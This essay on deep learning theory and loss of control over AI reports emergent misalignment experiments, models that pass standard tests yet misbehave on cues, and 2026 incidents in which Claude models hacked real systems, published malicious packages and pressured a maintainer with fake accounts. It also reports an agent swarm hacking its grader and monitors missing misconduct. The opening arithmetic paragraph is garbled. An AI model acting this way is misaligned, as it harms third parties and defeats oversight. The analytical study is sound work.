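Multiplying 2 by 6 can be done by adding their exponents, 2 and 3. The sum is 5, and the number with exponent 5 is also 5, which is correct because 12 is 5 on this clock. Multiplication thus becomes addition, and the exponents go round in a circle too. Analyzing the network by exponent instead of by number showed that a few frequencies stood out and that the network used the same kind of clock as before.

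Mathematicians had known this for centuries, so the right description was available once somebody thought of it. Nobody has such a description for most of what a language model does. A comment under the essay on superposition illustrates the problem with entropy, a physical measure of disorder. Someone who had never heard of entropy would see a neuron that tracks it respond to heat and, for no apparent reason, to gases mixing. They would call the neuron polysemantic, even though it has one precise meaning.

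Theory could also explain why a network forms one mechanism rather than another. The argument about weight decay does this for grokking, and both learning mechanics and singular learning theory aim to do it more generally. Engineers can then use the explanation. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), researchers already knew which mechanism they wanted, so they could remove some of a network's freedom to memorize to make it learn modular addition sooner.

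In return, interpretability gives theorists specific algorithms to explain. After researchers found the clock algorithm, theorists began to study why training produces it. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extended the problem from two numbers to as many as five and found that grokking becomes weaker as the number grows. Such results are still far from explaining language models, but they give theorists a known answer to check their calculations against.

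Interpretability might also help fill the theory's largest gap, its lack of a description of data. A catalogue of a language model's features is a rough, incomplete list of the patterns that one network found in its training text. If theorists could work out from such lists how common and strong the patterns are, they could try to calculate which ones a larger model will learn next, as Saxe and colleagues did for linear networks.

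## How a lack of understanding could lead to a loss of control

Companies release models without being able to rule out dangerous plans inside them. They train a model, test it and put it to work. Some people fear that this will end in a loss of control, a situation in which nobody can correct, stop or direct an AI system in time to prevent harm. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a network for what it does, whatever mechanism it uses.
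2. Networks with different mechanisms can therefore pass the same tests.
3. The tests cover only a few of the situations that the network will meet.
4. In some other situation the mechanisms lead to different behaviour, and the network in use does something harmful.
5. The system is so fast or so widely used that it does serious harm before people respond.

Every step has to hold. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be only 33% likely.

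### Equal scores, different networks

The first step simply describes gradient descent. The loss depends on the network's output, so it doesn't penalise a right output reached for the wrong reason. Suppose the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. "Multiply by 3" and "add 4" both have a loss of zero, but for an input of 5 the first gives 15 and the second gives 9. Weight decay favours some mechanisms over others, but only because their weights are smaller.

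In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the right answer in the training data, so training rewarded the network for using them.

Often the data don't favour any one mechanism. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary photographs and on altered ones:

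| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the altered pictures. A larger network with far more training data had the same problem, though its scores on pixelated pictures varied by only 0.8 points, less than those of the smaller networks.

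They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera in the training data, but not for a fifth type. A clinic with that camera could not have told from the standard test which copy it was getting.

This is strong evidence that networks with equal scores can behave differently in new conditions. But the harm in these cases is a wrong answer, such as mistaking a pixelated dog for a cat, which doesn't cause a loss of control. That would require a network to do something both competent and harmful.

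### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported behaviour closer to this in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for ordinary code, paired with answers that contained security holes the assistant did not mention. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment and published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release on the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers still have to find out why it happens.

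After the training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to a chosen set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, Nature Asia reports. In one answer, it said that AI should enslave humanity. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Spanish-language news report. Betley attributed this to more powerful models being better at generalizing, which he said lets malice learned in a technical setting spread to other areas. If he is right, scaling could make this problem worse.

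*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that the team also ran. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. What the examples imply about the assistant also seems to matter, and in the main experiment the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

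Experts do not seem to have expected this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) called the effect surprising because "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil" are such different ideas. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *Nature* that the field is observing phenomena that don't fit its theories. He compared it to the early study of animal behaviour, when researchers watched animals only in laboratories and missed important things. Both comments were made after the fact, however, and forecasts recorded beforehand would be better evidence.

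Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) that researchers caused this failure by training the model in a particular way. It did not arise on its own in the chatbots that most people use.

### What later work explained

Wang and colleagues found that misalignment can also come from training data unrelated to programming. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, while models trained on correct answers did not. One model that had learned bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more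 misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find in a large dataset.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A grader gives only a score, which contains far less information than a complete answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model probably already had a representation of general misbehaviour, and that training only had to strengthen it.

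They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that looked most promising and tested each one by amplifying it. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results with four open models, then searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found stories about villains and domination.

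This explains what changes inside the model but not why the change is so broad. A network could have learned to write bad code and otherwise behave as before. *Follow the Gradient* summarizes one proposed answer, that general misbehaviour is a more stable solution than narrow misbehaviour and has a lower loss. This resembles Wilson's argument that networks tend to learn simple solutions, since behaving badly in general may well be simpler than behaving badly only when writing Python.

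Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the data imply, or to the training process. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that each explanation rests on different models, data and code, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Reported rates also depend heavily on the questions and on how the grader scores the answers. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a common test with 3,202 items and applied it to eight models and 13 datasets. In matched controls, which had the same prompts but harmless answers, the effect was close to zero. Models with nearly the same overall rate could still misbehave in quite different ways.

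When fine-tuning makes a model misbehave, it might have worn away the model's good training or strengthened a particular bad tendency. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) explains that these two processes produce the same behaviour, and that researchers can distinguish them only by measuring the model's internal activity.

### Models that pass the standard questions

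Wang and colleagues could apparently repair a misaligned model with only 200 harmless examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text. This instruction made the prompt look a little like the training data.

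| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned | 25.0% misaligned |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also did well on plain questions and badly on those that resembled code. Even the educational control from the original study was misaligned in GPT-4.1 when the prompt resembled its training examples.

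In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and scored as well as before on a truthfulness test. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

This is the best evidence for the middle of the argument, because the same model passes a standard test and then does something harmful, in coherent sentences, when the situation changes slightly. But the experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs reduce misbehaviour overall. They also knew which cues to try because they had chosen the harmful examples. A developer who doesn't know that a few bad examples slipped into the training data would have no reason to test a cue such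 as fishing trips.

More testing helps only up to a point. If 10,000 test conversations contain no harmful answers, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided real conversations are like those in the test. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations would pass this test nine times out of ten. If it then had 100 million conversations a day, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers in that time.

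### Security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models that companies had already tested did harmful things in a situation nobody had tested. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during exercises, built by an outside partner, that measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

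Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model wrongly thought it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped its attack when it realized its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying it should not have relied on what Claude *said* it believed. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when staff showed them the same evidence one piece at a time. When staff edited the record to make it more obvious that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence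 was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring conclusions that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks probably did not reward it directly. Anthropic also found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. Less reassuringly, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when staff told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

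Nothing in Anthropic's tests before release had led the company to expect misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The misbehaviour supports the claim that tests miss important situations, and it is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies because nobody set out to produce it.

A separate case occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the situation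 at AISI for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even though, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

### Did people respond in time?

The claim that a system will do serious harm before people respond has the weakest support. People did not lose the ability to stop a model in any of these incidents. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI caught its case quickly and that the attack failed. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. Engineers fully understand network settings, so a theory of deep learning would not have prevented that mistake.

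Still, people were slow to notice. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August while going through old records. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person could have stepped in, unlike with the machines Wiener feared, which would act too fast for human criticism. But the few bad runs were hard to find among an enormous number of harmless ones. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

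Automatic monitors can do this faster, and Anthropic reports that its new ones reliably block such behaviour as it happens. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated.

Wide use adds a danger that was absent from these incidents. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave is likely to affect the others too. A company can replace one bad employee, but if it has given a thousand jobs to copies of one model, it may have to stop all of them at once. Stopping them would be much harder in a hospital's systems than in a security exercise, though there is no record so far of people being unable to stop them.

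### Anaesthetics and storms

A dog's owner can control the dog without understanding it, despite what Hopfield suggested in his Nobel Prize interview. The same is true of anaesthetics, where much more is at stake. Surgeons have used ether and its successors since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Anaesthetists can control the drugs because they know from trials how much to give, watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and can reduce the dose.

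Storms are the opposite case. Meteorologists understand them well enough to forecast them days ahead, but nobody can turn a hurricane around.

Controlling something without understanding it depends on experience. Doctors can rely on experience with a drug because it is the same molecule in the pharmacy as in the trial, and new patients have much the same bodies as earlier ones. AI companies replace their models every few months and give them new tools and tasks, so past experience is a less reliable guide to how the models will behave.

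People can also control a system from outside by limiting what it can reach. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. The institute paused its riskiest security tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing about two months later with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This kind of control requires no knowledge of the model's mechanism, but it makes the model less useful. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and customers want agents that can send emails and change files.

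### A patient who recognizes the trial

Drug trials also depend on the drug behaving the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, and it does, because a molecule isn't aware of the trial. Patients are aware of it and may feel better because they expect to, so researchers don't tell them who receives the real drug.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Developers therefore can't assume that they are observing ordinary behaviour. This doesn't make 96% of the results worthless, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without being sure of it, and may still behave as it would elsewhere.

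In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the choices changed, or whether they changed for the better. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* gives some evidence for an earlier Claude Mythos model. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested, misbehaviour rose only modestly, and the model did not turn out to be secretly malicious.

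This makes the good news from 2026 hard to interpret. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Biased reasoning has generally declined across Anthropic's models, and additional alignment training reduced it in an experiment. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment but mentioned being tested significantly more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. The training experiment is a good reason to think that at least part of the improvement is real. Even so, after the incidents, Anthropic raised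 its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm directly. In the September cases, a model treated the real internet as an exercise and did things there that it might have refused to do if it had taken the situation seriously. More realistic tests would give developers better evidence, but they might also teach models that a realistic situation is often a test.

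Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as fake, because the model may reason the same way about a real one. Good test results, however, are less informative for a model than they would be for a drug.

The comparison with medicine still partly holds for monitoring after release. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and developers can likewise monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test for a model to detect. This works if the first harms are small and visible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

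## Should understanding come before further scaling?

If models are getting harder to monitor, developers could stop building more powerful ones until people understand the existing ones. Few public appeals have asked for exactly that. Most ask developers to wait until their systems are safe, and people can sometimes make something safe without understanding it, as doctors did with anaesthetics.

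### The 2023 letter

Hopfield signed the best-known appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and observed by every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly.

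"Pause Giant AI Experiments" complained, among other things, that companies were racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". But it did not make understanding a condition for ending the pause. It asked laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The word "interpretable" appears once, in a list of eight qualities that research should aim for. A developer could in principle have met the condition with a model that nobody understood. Six months might be enough to write protocols, but no theorist expected to explain deep learning in that time.

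The letter's threshold for a pause was vague. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, whereas the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) refer to larger ones, and a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether a new model was larger.

By May 5, 2023, 27,565 people had signed the letter. Its critics also disagreed with one another. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose paper on language models is the first work the letter cites, objected that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harm that companies were already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI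 research at Meta, thought governments should regulate products and leave research alone.

No major developer announced a pause. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month pause might have changed little at OpenAI. Within about a year, Google and Anthropic had released models roughly as capable as GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI in the same month the letter appeared.

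Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have put the time to good use. He compares research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison is fair for deception and computer attacks, which those models were barely capable of, but it fits theory less well, since researchers found the clock algorithm, superposition and the edge of stability in networks far smaller than GPT-4. Theorists would have had plenty of useful work to do during a pause, though they did much of it without one.

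### A ban with conditions

In October 2025, the same institute organised a shorter and stricter statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines as AI vastly more capable than humans. According to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

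More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hinton was among them, though he had not signed the 2023 letter. His reason at the time was that people in China would not stop if people in America did.

The statement would not restrict an ordinary larger model, and it gives developers no way to tell in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. Since loss is a poor guide to abilities, a company might find out only afterwards. The statement's consensus condition, however, comes closer to a call for understanding than the 2023 letter does. Scientists could agree that a weak system is safe after testing it thoroughly, but it is hard to see how testing alone could bring them to agree about a system that is more capable than they are and can recognize a test.

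### Rahimi and LeCun

Researchers were arguing about whether theory should come before practice even before the calls to pause chatbot development. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and dyeing, but noted that they also believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care or public debate.

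Rahimi told the audience about an engineer whose network's error rate rose from under 25% to nearly 100% after somebody changed how a software library rounded numbers. He also complained about batch normalization, a popular technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers and speeds up training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn, but Rahimi knew of no good evidence for this. The next year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deliberately made the shift worse, and the technique still helped. Thousands of engineers had been using it successfully even though the accepted explanation was apparently wrong.

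LeCun, then at Facebook, replied within days that he fundamentally disagreed. He wrote that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone could explain them, citing the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. He added that a preference for methods with good theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, even though the networks worked. This neglect did happen, partly because many people took a weak theoretical guarantee as a sign that a network would perform badly, and it is a real drawback of putting theory first.

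Rahimi wanted more simple experiments and simple theorems, but he was not asking anyone to stop. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding. They disagreed about whether the lack of it was a reason to hold back, and LeCun argued mainly from history.

### What it cost to build first

His examples are accurate, but he left out the accidents. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of such engines in 1824. Meanwhile, engineers raised the pressure in their boilers, and boilers exploded. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to burst boilers on purpose, and found that some popular explanations for the explosions, such as exploding hydrogen, were wrong. Congress passed a strict inspection law in 1852. Even so, the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi in 1865 with a patched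 boiler and more than five times its permitted number of passengers, killing more than 1,100 people.

Boilers became safer through knowledge of iron, valves and water levels. Carnot's theory describes how much work an engine can get out of heat, which does little to make a weak boiler safer. A theory of deep learning could likewise improve models while their safety depends on a less elegant study of how they fail.

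Aircraft followed a similar course. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, more than a decade before Ludwig Prandtl published a good theory of wings, but they had measured the lift of some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. The early jets show the limits of such testing. Two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. While the fleet was grounded, engineers put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. It tore open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. A section of cabin had lasted well over 10,000 in the manufacturer's own test, but engineers had overloaded that section beforehand, which strengthened the metal at its weakest points.

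Grounding the Comets worked because each crash was separate and investigators could learn from it. Learning from accidents is reasonable for technologies that fail one boiler or one aircraft at a time, but it doesn't work for a failure like Hopfield's ice-nine, which can happen only once.

### Where the science came first

Nuclear physicists worked in the opposite order. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and four years later Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago. The team had already built about 30 smaller piles of graphite and uranium that could not sustain a reaction, and used measurements from them to calculate how large the reactor had to be.

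They also knew beforehand why they would be able to control it, which would have been dangerous to learn by trial and error. In the Chicago reactor, each generation of neutrons was at most about 1.0006 times as large as the one before, so the reaction took at least about 1,155 generations to double. If every neutron came out at once, a generation would last about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would double in little more than a second. But in 1939 physicists had found that a small share of the neutrons, less than 1%, come out seconds late. This stretches the average generation to nearly a tenth of a second and the doubling time to more than a minute and a half, which gives a person time to push in a control rod.

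The first full-scale reactor still surprised the physicists. It started normally at Hanford, in Washington State, in September 1944, and then shut itself down. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. No earlier reactor had run at high enough power to make the problem obvious. Hanford could reach full power because engineers from the chemical company DuPont had added, as a safety margin, about a third more fuel channels than the physicists asked for. As Hopfield's argument would lead us to expect, knowledge of smaller reactors had not entirely carried over to the larger one.

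Biologists tried a pause in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked others to put off two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would use genes from animal viruses. About seven months later, some 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

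Hopfield compared AI with gene editing, but the biologists who paused their experiments did not wait until they understood the danger before resuming. They resumed with safeguards, then relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the risks were small. They also had advantages that AI developers lack, since few laboratories could do the experiments, public agencies funded most of them, and nobody lost a market by waiting. The 2023 letter's examples of technologies that societies have paused, such as human cloning, are also weak precedents because no large industry depended on them.

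### Studying models that don't exist yet

The Hanford reactor is a good argument against waiting for a complete science. Some properties appear only in the full-sized system, so nobody can study them until someone builds it. Researchers could not have learned much from GPT-2 about models that recognize tests or break into computers.

But researchers already have plenty of models to study. Attribution graphs gave no satisfying explanation for most prompts, and models have since become more capable. Anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3 and study it. The objection shows that the science can't be finished before scaling continues, but developers could still learn what they can from each model before starting the next. Fermi's team also built in steps and measured at each one. This works only if no single step is dangerous, and nobody has a calculation like Fermi's for how large a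 step developers can safely take.

### Theory as an accelerator

Understanding can also make scaling faster. μP already lets developers tune a large model with less compute by experimenting on a small one, and Simon and colleagues want theory to be useful to engineers in this way. A theory that made training ten times as efficient could let developers build the systems that worry Hopfield sooner.

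How much this matters depends on what limits developers. If only their budgets limit them, a better theory means more capable models. A cap on capability would prevent this, whereas a cap on computation would still let developers do more with the same number of operations. This is a good reason to prefer capability limits, if anyone can measure capability reliably.

The kind of understanding matters too. A tool that detects deception in a finished model probably helps safety more than it helps training. But the two overlap, since Anthropic used its monitoring of internal features to find and fix faults in training.

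### When only some developers stop

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The American and Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most, have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

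The 2023 signatories addressed the worry about authoritarian states by asking for a pause that was verifiable and included everyone. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the worry applies to a pause by one side, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that all the relevant parties joined. Amodei's two other reasons against pausing, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or of how the company would notice that it was wrong.

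I think only an agreement between governments would rule the objection out, but the objection is weaker for shorter pauses. A company that is several months ahead loses little by waiting six weeks, while waiting ten years for a theory would let others overtake it. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would make promises easier to check, at least in countries that allow the evaluators in. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have so far had less access than employees.

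### How fast the models are improving

The case for waiting would be weaker if understanding were keeping up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Banning only larger training runs might therefore leave much of the speed-up in place.

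Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But the models are improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff overestimated or other things, such as waiting for experiments to finish, are holding the research back.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. His reasoning is another form of the objection about theory, since explaining why progress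 is fast also teaches others how to achieve it.

By Wiener's standard, people's understanding has to speed up as much as the machines do. In April 2025, Amodei expected reliable interpretability within five to ten years. If models improved at 1.9 times their old pace, they would make as much progress in five years as they would have made in nine and a half at the old pace.

### Could AI produce the theory?

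If AI can speed up its own development, it may also work out how AI works. Its record in mathematics makes this plausible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes how answers to long-standing mathematical questions began arriving one after another in a Slack thread after OpenAI upgraded a model. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently. Both proofs, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote about that week, come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

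Such models seem suited to parts of the theory of deep learning because the problems are already in mathematical form. For example, theorists would like to extend the edge-of-stability result to training on small random batches and to solve the equations for very wide networks that learn features.

The larger gaps are problems that nobody has stated precisely. For example, nobody can say exactly which statistics of human language determine what a network learns, and researchers have no agreed definition of a feature. VP ≠ VNP, by contrast, had a precise statement for more than forty years before anyone proved it. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but researchers would have to find out by experiment whether those assumptions describe a real network. Many predictions about training are easy to test, so an AI's theory of deep learning would be easier to check than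 its advice on foreign policy.

Simon and colleagues want a theory that makes deep learning less mysterious to the people who learn the theory. An AI might produce equations that predict a network's behaviour perfectly but that no person can follow. Such equations wouldn't meet this standard. Engineers could still use them, but people would then be relying on one system they don't understand for assurance about another. Experiments would expose false claims in such a theory more easily than things the AI had left out.

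Free Press Journal reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with how much it could speed up pretraining. Developers could narrow that gap by giving each new model to safety researchers first, one of the measures Amodei now proposes.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

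On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he said no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require Anthropic and other companies to wait 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work.

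Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who signed the 2023 letter, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens the new offer to slowing to about 85 km/h. Over six more generations of Claude, the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Theory would be especially hard to classify, since a result such as μP could be counted either way.

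The critics are right about the size of the delay. But the delay does show that a leading company can postpone a large training run without being forced to by an accident, which no developer did in 2023.

### Limits measured by perplexity

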